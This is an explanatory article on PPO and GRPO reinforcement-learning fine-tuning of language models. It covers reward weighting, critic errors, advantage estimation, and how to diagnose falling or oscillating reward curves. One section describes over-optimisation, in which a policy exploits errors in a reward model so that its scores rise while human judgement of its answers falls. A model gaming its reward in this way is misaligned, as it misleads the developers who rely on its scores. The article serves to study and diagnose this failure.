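# Falling and oscillating rewards in PPO fine-tuning of language models, and how several reward terms are weighted

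## How PPO trains a language model on several rewards

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers use to fine-tune language models after the initial training on text. In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour, receives a number (the reward) that rates it, and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. For a language model, the behaviour is a written response to a prompt. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

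The reward is often a weighted sum of terms, one for each thing the developer wants. For example, one term may reward correct answers, another may reward answers that people like to read, and a third may penalize the model for drifting too far from where it started. PPO trains the model to increase the sum, but individual terms can still fall. The score used as a proxy for human preference can decline, oscillate or collapse in the middle of a run, sometimes while the weighted total is still rising. The average reward on held-out prompts can do the same. Finding the cause requires knowing how PPO calculates the many quantities it uses to get from a response to an update.

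### One step in outline

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A typical run keeps three more networks in memory. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the training code measures how far the policy drifts from it. The reward model scores finished responses. The critic, or value model, predicts how much reward is still to come from a partly written response. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on this kind of training, puts the weights of the four networks at about 56 gigabytes for a policy of 7 billion parameters, not counting the memory that training itself uses.

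A PPO step begins with a batch of prompts, usually several hundred. The policy samples a response to each, the reward functions score the responses, the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the critic predicts the reward still to come at every token. The code uses these numbers to compute an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the outcome after that token was than the critic had predicted. It then adjusts the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and trains the critic on the same batch. The code then discards the batch, and the updated policy samples new responses.

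### The reward terms and their sum

Suppose a developer is training a model to answer school mathematics questions. The task reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, which a few lines of code can check. The preference reward is meant to measure whether people like the explanation. No simple rule can check that, so this reward comes from a reward model.

A reward model learns from comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. For each pair the network minimises

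$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the network's score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above its rival. The difference between two scores then estimates the log odds that a labeller will prefer the first response: a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73 per cent.

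This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, so a score of 0 does not correspond to any fixed level of quality. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores before starting PPO so that responses written by the labellers averaged 0. Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the loss also does not directly constrain how scores for different prompts compare.

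The scale is a little less arbitrary, because the gap between two scores is measured in log odds, but it reflects how often labellers agree. The fitted gap is 1 where they agree on 73 per cent of pairs and nearly 3 where they agree on 95 per cent, whether or not the better response is three times better for users. On pairs where the labels never conflict, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the spread of scores also depends on how long the reward model trained. This scale is unrelated to the 0 and 1 of the task reward, so a weight on the preference reward means little until one knows how widely its scores vary.

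With $n$ reward terms, the quantity that PPO tries to raise is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_n r_n - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}$$

Each $r_i$ is one reward and each $w_i$ is its weight. With a weight of 1 on the task reward and 0.5 on the preference reward, a correct answer that scores 1 adds as much to the total as two points of preference score. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The code estimates the divergence for a single response by summing, over its tokens, the logarithm of the policy's probability minus the logarithm of the reference model's. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, which means training past the point where a higher score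 still corresponds to a better response.

Two invented responses to the same question show how the terms combine when $\beta = 0.05$. Response A is correct but curt, while response B has a warm explanation but the wrong answer.

| | Task reward | Preference reward | Weighted total | KL | Total after KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.5 |
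| Average | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.75 |

By the reward model's estimate, about 77 per cent of labellers would prefer B, but A has the higher total. If the developer raises the weight on the preference reward from 0.5 to 1, the totals after the penalty become 1.2 for A and 1.3 for B, so B ranks higher. The later stages of the step use only the total, so the update treats a point earned by correctness the same as a point earned by style.

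### A reward for every token

PPO updates the policy token by token, whereas the scores apply to whole responses. The usual solution is to pay the weighted total at the last token and to charge the KL penalty at every token. Write $S$ for the weighted total $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_n r_n$, $T$ for the number of tokens in the response, $a_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ for everything before it (the prompt and the response so far). The reward at position $t$ is then

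$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t & t < T \\ S - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t & t = T \end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{KL}_t = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

with $\pi_\theta$ for the policy's probabilities and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's. Summed over the response, these token rewards give back $R$. A single $\mathrm{KL}_t$ can be negative, when the policy finds a token less likely than the reference model does, and the policy then earns a small bonus at that position. The penalty is a cost only on average.

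### The critic and the advantages

A total of 1.0 is good news on a question where the policy normally earns 0.2 and bad news on one where it normally earns 1.4. PPO therefore compares what happened with what the critic predicted. Write $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction, just before token $t$, of all the reward still to come, KL charges included. The surprise at one token is

$$\delta_t = \tilde r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

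or the reward just received, plus the new prediction, minus the old one. After the last token no reward remains and the new prediction counts as 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ would make distant rewards count for less. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that practitioners set it to 1 for language models, since the score rates the response as a whole.

The surprise at a single token leans heavily on the critic. Waiting for the actual outcome and subtracting $V(s_t)$ avoids that, but lets in the chance effects of every token sampled afterwards. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blends the two:

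$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of token $t$, $l$ counts the positions after it, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on later surprises shrinks. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate surprise counts, so the estimate has little noise, but any error in the critic biases the update. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum becomes the actual reward from $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$, which avoids that bias but is much noisier. A common choice for language models is 0.95.

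Response A can serve again, shrunk to four tokens with a $\mathrm{KL}_t$ of 1 each and some made-up predictions from the critic:

| Token | Reward $\tilde r_t$ | Prediction $V(s_t)$ | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat A_t$ at $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

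After the second token, the critic's prediction dropped from 0.70 to 0.50. That token would have an advantage of −0.25 at $\lambda = 0$, so PPO would make it less likely, but an advantage of +0.35 at $\lambda = 1$, so PPO would make it more likely. The direction of the update can therefore depend on how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic, even when the response and its score stay the same. For early tokens in a long response, even $\lambda = 0.95$ relies mostly on the critic. A hundred tokens before the end, the final surprise is multiplied by $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006, so the score affects the advantage almost entirely through the critic's predictions.

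The critic is trained by regression, which reduces the squared difference between its prediction and a target at each token. The target is the advantage plus the old prediction (for the second token, 0.31 + 0.70 = 1.01). In the standard set-up, the critic predicts one number for the whole mixture of rewards, so it doesn't predict the correctness and style rewards separately. Ouyang and colleagues started their critic from the reward model's weights, which gives it sensible predictions early in the run.

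### The clipped update

Sampling responses is expensive, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first of them the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the data have gone slightly stale. PPO tracks this with the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy at the moment of sampling, and it maximises the average over all tokens of

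$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective increases as the probability rises to 0.36 and is flat beyond that. If its advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.24 and is flat below that. When the ratio has moved the wrong way, for instance because a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still pulls the probability back.

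Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio past the limit, but the ratio can still end up well outside the range because all tokens share the same network weights, so updates made for other tokens also change it. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best penalty on divergence from the old policy averaged 0.74, and training with no restraint averaged −0.39, which was negative because of one task. The policies had two hidden layers of 64 units, so the experiment is good evidence for restraining the update somehow, but weak evidence about the right $\varepsilon$ for a language model.

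Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain changes to the policy, but relative to different models. Clipping compares the policy with its version at the start of the current batch, so small changes can add up to a large one over many batches. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which normally stays fixed for the whole run. According to Lambert, many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch. The probability ratio that PPO clips is then always 1, so clipping has no effect and only the KL penalty restrains the policy.

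Many implementations also rescale the advantages in a batch to mean 0 and variance 1 before the update, which steadies the size of the gradients. With this rescaling, doubling every $w_i$ and $\beta$ together changes almost nothing once the critic has adjusted to the new scale, because only their ratios affect the rescaled advantages.

### GRPO, the relative without a critic

Much of the recent evidence on training with several rewards comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to avoid the cost of a critic about as large as the policy, and the difficulty of training one to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

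$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $\mathrm{std}$ is the standard deviation. With several reward terms, $r_i$ is in the simplest case the weighted total $S$ of that response. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, so GRPO has no GAE and no $\lambda$, though it keeps PPO's clipping. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss as a separate term. Many recent reasoning runs drop it altogether. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, only the KL term still produces a gradient. Because of these differences, a failure that starts in the critic cannot occur in GRPO, and one that starts in the division by the standard deviation need not occur in PPO.

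### The curves a run produces

The training software averages the scores in each batch and plots them against the number of steps. Each reward term has its own curve, so the example has one for the task reward and one for the preference reward. Some logs show $r_i$ and others $w_i r_i$, which affects only the height of a curve while the weights stay fixed. There are also curves for the weighted total $S$ and for the total after the KL penalty, $R$. For the two sample responses, the four values are 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.75, as in the bottom row of the first table. PPO updates the model to increase $R$. GRPO has no exact counterpart to this curve because its KL penalty is not part of the reward. A plot labelled "reward" may therefore include the KL penalty in one experiment and leave it out in another.

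All of these curves can also be computed on held-out prompts, which are never used for updates. The current policy answers them, the same reward functions score the answers, and the average is the validation reward, either for one term or for the total. Its usefulness depends on how separate these prompts are from the training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and validation sets. The validation reward can show when a policy does well only on familiar prompts. But even with a clean split, the validation preference reward comes from the same reward model as the training reward, so an error in that model will usually inflate both curves alike.

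Four other quantities help in interpreting the reward curves: the KL divergence from the reference model, the share of tokens whose ratio lies outside the clipping range, the length of the responses, and the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads probability over many tokens and near zero when it puts almost all of it on one. Lambert gives rough ranges but warns that they vary by model, task and algorithm. A KL divergence that rises gradually to between 2 and 5 counts as healthy, and one above 10 counts as an explosion. A clipped share of 5 to 30 per cent is normal, while more than half suggests that the policy is changing too fast.

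## What a falling or oscillating reward curve can mean

Each point on a reward curve is an average over a few hundred sampled responses. It can fall because the policy is writing worse responses, because the evaluation happened to sample harder prompts, because the plotted number includes a growing KL penalty, or because the policy is increasing one reward while lowering another. Developers can rarely tell these cases apart from the curve alone, so they need other measurements from the same run. The table lists the most useful ones for five common patterns.

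| Pattern | What to compare it with | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward falls | Entropy, response length, KL, critic error, the responses themselves | Whether the policy has collapsed or the evaluation code has a fault |
| One term falls while the total rises | Average and spread of each term, multiplied by its weight | Which terms account for the rise |
| The raw score rises while the penalised total falls | KL summed over the response, $\beta$, response length | Whether the penalty has outgrown the gain |
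| The preference reward rises while human judgement falls | Blind comparisons by people, response length, KL | Whether the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model |
| The curve swings without a trend | Number of prompts, spread of scores, curves of the other terms, critic error | Whether the swings are larger than sampling noise |

### Swings without a trend

Suppose the policy writes one response to each of 200 validation prompts, and the preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the average, which is its typical distance from the average over unlimited prompts, is then $1.0/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07. If two checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) are each scored on their own random sample, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $\sqrt{0.07^2 + 0.07^2}$, or about 0.10. Even if the checkpoints are equally good, their averages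 will differ by up to about 0.2 in 95 per cent of such comparisons, so a drop from 1.0 to 0.85 is weak evidence of any change. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average reward makes the problem worse. Among 20 equally good checkpoints, the highest average will be about 0.13 above the true value, so the next evaluation will probably look like a decline. Verma's (2026) catalogue of failed and repaired runs, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7 per cent on about 36 questions from a trivia set and 55.6 per cent on 500 questions from the same set. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and about 4 with 500.

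Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint makes the comparison less noisy, because a hard prompt then lowers both averages. If half of the variance in the example comes from differences between prompts, and these affect both checkpoints equally, the margin on the difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.14. The smaller margin applies only if the analysis compares the two scores prompt by prompt. A more direct check is to evaluate one checkpoint several times with fresh samples. If its averages vary as widely as the curve swings, sampling noise alone can explain the swings.

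Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed, and a larger validation set does not reduce this variation. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two training settings takes about 16 runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 100. A single run that stops oscillating after a change of learning rate is therefore poor evidence that the learning rate was the cause.

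When the swings exceed the noise, the next step is to examine the curve of each reward term. If all the curves rise and fall together, the cause is probably something that affects the whole policy, such as an overly large update. If one rises whenever another falls, the policy is moving between different ways of earning the total reward. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports this alternation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO to write summaries. The reward was the unweighted sum of three scores: whether the summary was supported by the source, whether it covered the main ideas, and whether it was concise. The policy switched between improving one score and improving another, reached a reasonable balance partway through training, and ended with a collapse in one of the three.

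The balanced checkpoint in the middle of the run shows that the model could do fairly well on all three scores at once, so a conflict between the rewards does not fully explain how the run ended. Han and colleagues blame PPO's instability, but they were proposing a rival method, and their comparison does not separate the effect of the critic from that of the step size or the scale of each reward.

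### One term falls while the total rises

The weighted total can hide changes in its terms. In the earlier mathematics example, the task reward has a weight of 1 and the preference reward a weight of 0.5. If accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the average preference score falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the total goes from 1.0 to 1.05. With 200 prompts and a preference spread of 1.0, both terms have changed by more than chance would normally produce, but the change in the total is within the noise. A developer who plots only the total would see a flat line and might conclude that training had stalled.

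A steady total reward can also hide a fall in the term that matters most. Verma trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, using an optimiser from the GRPO family and a weighted sum of correctness and several measures of search behaviour. The training reward stayed near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, because the model had improved on secondary terms such as the cost of its searches. Logging each term separately would reveal the fall, but explaining why the optimiser favoured one term requires checking how the rewards conflict and how much each one varies.

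### The raw score rises while the penalised total falls

The plotted reward can fall while the raw score rises if it includes the KL penalty. For example, a policy's average score might have risen by 0.8 since the start of training while its KL divergence from the reference model has reached 20. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is $0.05 \times 20 = 1.0$, so the penalised total has changed by $0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$. At a KL of 16, the penalty would equal the gain.

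Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for the PPO code in the TRL library, lists the KL divergence, the penalty, and the score minus the penalty as separate metrics. The penalty uses the KL summed over the response, so it can grow with response length even if the policy moves no further from the reference model per token. For example, a KL of 20 over 200 tokens is 0.1 per token. At the same KL per token, a 300-token response has a KL of 30, which raises the penalty by 0.5 if the KL coefficient is 0.05.

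The falling total is a real decline in the objective that PPO is meant to raise. The starting model has a KL of 0 and therefore no penalty, so a policy at −0.2 scores worse than the model it came from. A lasting decline means that the updates are moving the policy further from the starting model than the reward justifies, or that someone raised $\beta$ during the run. If people prefer the new responses anyway, $\beta$ may be too high for what the developer wants.

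### When every reward falls

Some simultaneous declines come from measurement errors. Verma describes runs in which the training and evaluation code formatted the prompt differently. The training reward rose while the evaluation score fell, and badly formatted answers were common in evaluation but absent in training. In another case, a reward function returned no value, and the training software silently counted it as zero. Reading a few dozen responses alongside their scores will often reveal such errors.

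If the responses really are worse, the policy may have collapsed. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines collapse as the reward dropping below half its value within 50 gradient steps and staying there for at least 10. This excludes a single bad evaluation. A developer whose rewards can be negative would need a different rule, because half of a negative number is higher than the number itself.

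Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, trained GPT-2 models with PPO on multi-turn games and dialogues. On some tasks, mainly a maze task, performance rose briefly and then collapsed. They tried to stabilise training by tuning the KL coefficient and adding a loss for imitating example data, but wrote that they were uncertain of the cause. The maze reward was a fixed rule that subtracted one point for every move that did not reach the goal, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain that collapse. The critic, the step size and the KL penalty remain possible causes.

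A wide search for settings does not always solve the problem either. Han and colleagues also used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model on conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless response. They tried three established codebases and more than 20 combinations of settings, and still found training unstable. This shows that the task was difficult for PPO as they ran it, but does not identify why. Ouyang and colleagues had already used PPO successfully on other preference data.

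A more recent case comes from Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on conversations between children and caregivers, then fine-tuned it with PPO on four different rewards, each in a separate run:

| Reward | Course of the training reward |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with a larger model's reply | Low for many steps, then a steady rise |
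| Similarity in meaning to that reply | A modest, gradual rise |
| Quality score from 0 to 5, given by a language model | A rise of about 0.5, a decline from about step 3,000, and a sharp drop before the first epoch ended |
| Rank of the reply's probability under the larger model | A rise from about 0.2 to 0.6, then a dip to about 0.5 after the first epoch |

An epoch, one pass over the training prompts, took 13,750 steps in the run with the quality score. Each run had only one reward, so competition between reward terms cannot have caused the drop. The choice of reward may have mattered, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the fourth run had a lower learning rate, a different KL setting and fewer prompts than the others. Padovani and colleagues also say that they did not search extensively for good settings. Their curves show that a reward can fall even when it is the only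 one, but they do not establish that this kind of reward tends to fall.

None of the three papers establishes the cause, because none changes one suspected factor while holding the rest fixed. YSS and colleagues came closer with experiments on DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They chose four combinations of model and dataset known to collapse, and saw entropy rise sharply as the reward fell. When they filtered out the token updates that a formula predicted would raise entropy most, all four runs stayed stable throughout the experiment. When they also removed the updates predicted to lower entropy most, all four collapsed earlier than the unfiltered runs, in one case at about step 250 instead of 500. Learning from fewer tokens therefore cannot explain the improvement. The result is good evidence that entropy growth contributed to these collapses, but it doesn't show how common this cause is, because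 the runs were chosen for their instability.

### Early signs of collapse

Verma reports that most failed runs showed warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly broke. Verma recommends watching five quantities: entropy, the reward and its spread, KL, gradient size, and the rate of badly formatted answers. In the most common failure in Verma's catalogue, entropy per token falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, usually between steps 20 and 50, and the responses to a prompt become identical. Verma suggests setting an alarm for when entropy stays below 0.10 for about 10 steps.

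That alarm would not have gone off during the collapses that YSS and colleagues studied, because entropy rose in them. The two findings are compatible. A policy with very low entropy keeps producing the same response, so it has no better responses to learn from. When entropy rises rapidly, the policy increasingly samples tokens to which it used to assign low probability. A sustained change in either direction deserves attention.

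Entropy before reinforcement learning begins may help predict how well the training will go. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared five checkpoints with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), each then trained with GRPO on three seeds. Checkpoints that started GRPO with lower entropy tended to peak at a lower share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over the 15 observations. Choosing the checkpoint with the best single-attempt accuracy, as is usual, would have meant starting from the worst one. This is stronger evidence than a single collapsed run because every condition was repeated, but all five checkpoints came from one family of models.

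When rewards are identical, GRPO gets no learning signal from them, but PPO still computes advantages, which consist mostly of the critic's errors and the KL penalties. If the code rescales advantages to a variance of 1, it magnifies these errors and penalties to the size of a normal learning signal. A shrinking spread of rewards together with a rising critic error is therefore a warning sign, particularly in PPO.

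Numerical thresholds do not transfer well. Verma suggests a maximum KL of about 0.5, whereas Lambert counts values between 2 and 5 as healthy. Such limits mean little unless the reader knows whether the code sums KL over a response or averages it over tokens. The catalogue draws on one author's runs on one or a few GPUs, with rewards that a program can check and mostly GRPO-family optimisers. Its step counts are therefore a weak guide to a PPO run with a learned preference reward. Because the catalogue collects failures, it is also a poor source for the rate of false alarms, which depends on how often successful runs show the same signs.

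### The preference reward rises while human judgement falls

An error in the reward model inflates both the training and validation curves, so detecting this pattern requires a separate judgement of the responses, ideally by people who compare outputs from two checkpoints without knowing which is which. Response length and KL help narrow down the cause. Verma describes one failure in which answers keep getting longer while correctness stays flat, and another in which KL rises and the text becomes repetitive while the reward holds steady or climbs. Both can be forms of over-optimisation, but the first can also come from how the loss averages over tokens.

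When Han and colleagues trained summarisation models for conciseness alone, PPO earned a higher conciseness reward than their own method, but GPT-4 judged PPO's summaries to be worse. This result compares two methods rather than two points in one run, and it relies on GPT-4 in place of human readers.

The four runs by Padovani and colleagues show that a reward curve can be a poor guide to other measures of ability. Reward rose steadily in the run that rewarded word overlap, but the model's score on a test of keeping track of objects in a text fell from 30.7 to 16.2. The run that rewarded the quality score was evaluated at step 5,000, when its reward was already declining, and reached 36.0 on the same test, the best of the four. With only one run per reward, this doesn't show that a falling curve is a good sign, but choosing between these models by the shape of their reward curves would have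 favoured the one that did worst on that test.

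## Errors in the critic

PPO uses the critic's predictions to compute advantages, so a systematic error in those predictions can make the policy worse from the first steps of training, even when the reward function scores every response correctly.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) give a clear case from mathematical reasoning in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* At ByteDance, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The model writes a long chain of thought (CoT), meaning its working, before it answers. A program checked only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The runs had no KL penalty. With standard PPO, accuracy on held-out problems fell from the start of training and the responses became much shorter. Since the reward did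 not depend on length, Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages.

### A critic copied from a reward model

The critic started as a copy of a reward model, as it had in the InstructGPT runs. A reward model is trained to score a response only at its last token. Training doesn't constrain its outputs at earlier tokens, which tend to be low because the response is still incomplete. The copied critic therefore predicts little reward near the beginning of a response and more towards the end, even if the chance of a correct answer stays the same throughout. PPO credits each rise in the prediction to the latest token.

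Suppose a four-token response earns 0.2, exactly the policy's average for that prompt, and no token made the outcome more or less likely. A correct critic would predict 0.2 at every position, and every advantage would be 0. A critic whose predictions climb gives a different result:

| Token | Prediction $V(s_t)$ | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
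| 1 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages in their own runs against token position and also found that earlier tokens had more inflated advantages. They concluded that this bias made the policy favour short responses.

The advantage formula suggests how that last step could work. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a policy that solves half of its problems has a true expected reward of 0. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts −0.8 at token 200 of a solution that normally takes 2,000. If the policy stops there with a wrong answer, the final token should have an advantage of −1, but it gets −1 − (−0.8) = −0.2. A lucky guess gets 1.8 instead of 1. A token that continues the solution gets only the rise in the critic's predictions over roughly the next 20 tokens, which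 is about 0.01 if they rise steadily. Because of the critic's error, stopping early is penalized too little when the answer is wrong and rewarded too much when it is right.

The remedy is value pretraining, which means training the critic before the policy. The developer freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and trains the critic to predict their actual rewards. PPO begins once the prediction error is low. With value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed in Yuan and colleagues' runs. This is good evidence that the initial critic caused the collapse, because pretraining doesn't change the reward, the data or the starting policy.

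During pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the critic learning the general range of the rewards, and the slow phase as it learning which tokens made success more likely. Stopping pretraining during the slow phase lowered the policy's later accuracy. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100, and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted in the longest run, but the 5-point drop between 100 and 150 steps may be chance, since it is no larger than the standard deviation between seeds that Verma measured in a different set-up.

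### How the reward fades with distance

Pretraining corrects the critic only at the start of the run, and the critic has to keep learning as the policy changes. But its training target for a token $k$ positions before the end shrinks the final reward by $\lambda^k$, the same factor as in the token's advantage. At $\lambda = 0.95$, almost none of the reward remains after 1,000 tokens, a modest length for this kind of response. The rest of the target consists of the critic's own predictions for later tokens, so an error near the end of a response can spread backwards to the targets of earlier tokens.

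At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel:

$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t) = \hat A_t + V(s_t) = \tilde r_t + \tilde r_{t+1} + \dots + \tilde r_T$$

With $\lambda = 1.0$, the critic's target is the reward the response eventually received. This target is noisy, since one attempt at a problem may succeed where the next fails, but regression averages over the noise. Noise does more harm to the policy update, so Yuan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.0$ for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages, which they call decoupled GAE. Decoupled GAE and value pretraining together make up their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

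Their argument that a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy update holds for the prediction $V(s_t)$ that the formula subtracts, but not for the predictions for later tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$ those remain in the sum, so a wrong critic still biases the policy. Decoupling helps by making the critic more accurate, but the policy still depends on the critic.

### What the repairs achieved

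The table gives the share of AIME 2024 problems that each model solved in a single attempt. All VC-PPO runs used $\lambda = 1.0$ for the critic.

| Method | Context limit (tokens) | $\lambda$ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 8,000 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 8,000 | none | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 8,000 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 8,000 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 8,000 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
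| VC-PPO | 8,000 | 1.0 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 16,000 | none | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO | 16,000 | 0.95 by default | 48.8 |

Yuan and colleagues report a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but those figures come from different context limits. At the shorter limit the rise is from 5.6 to about 42, which is still far too large for differences between random seeds to explain. GRPO, which has no critic, learned well from the same reward on which standard PPO failed. When GRPO succeeds and PPO fails on the same data, the critic is the first thing to check, and plotting average advantage against token position is an easy way to check it.

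In this paper's ablations, the run labelled as lacking decoupled GAE scored 29.4, the same as the run with $\lambda = 1.0$ for both networks, so it probably used that setting. If so, it shows the harm of a noisy policy update but gives little evidence of how a pretrained critic performs when its own $\lambda$ is 0.95.

The successor system fills that gap. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and added five further changes. The one that concerns the critic adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the response:

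$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This gives 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights on successive surprises then add up to 5 per cent of the response length, so the advantage has an effective horizon of 50 tokens in a response of 1,000 and 500 tokens in one of 10,000. A token at the start of a long response still receives almost none of the final reward directly. Its advantage depends on the critic, so the other two repairs remain necessary.

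The other changes were a higher upper limit for clipping (1.28 instead of 1.2), equal weight for every token in the batch, an extra loss for imitating correct responses, and 16 responses to each of 512 prompts instead of one response to each of 8,192. Standard PPO scored 5 on AIME 2024 and VAPO scored 60, both starting from the base version of the same Qwen model. Without value pretraining, the score was 11, and the run collapsed as standard PPO had. The score was 33 without decoupled GAE and 45 without the length-dependent $\lambda$. Removing any one of the other four changes gave scores between 46 and 55.

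These losses add up to more than twice the total gain, so the changes depend on one another and the losses cannot be read as shares of the improvement. Their order is still informative, because the three largest all involved changes to the critic or to how the policy uses it. Three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61 with no crashes. However, *VAPO* is not an independent replication, because the two papers share authors, a company and a model family.

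*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a paper from outside that group, used PPO to train an image generation model to draw the objects and arrangements described in a prompt. The final score was 0.54 without value pretraining, 0.64 with 15 iterations of it, and 0.59 with 100, which fits the suspicion that too much pretraining can hurt.

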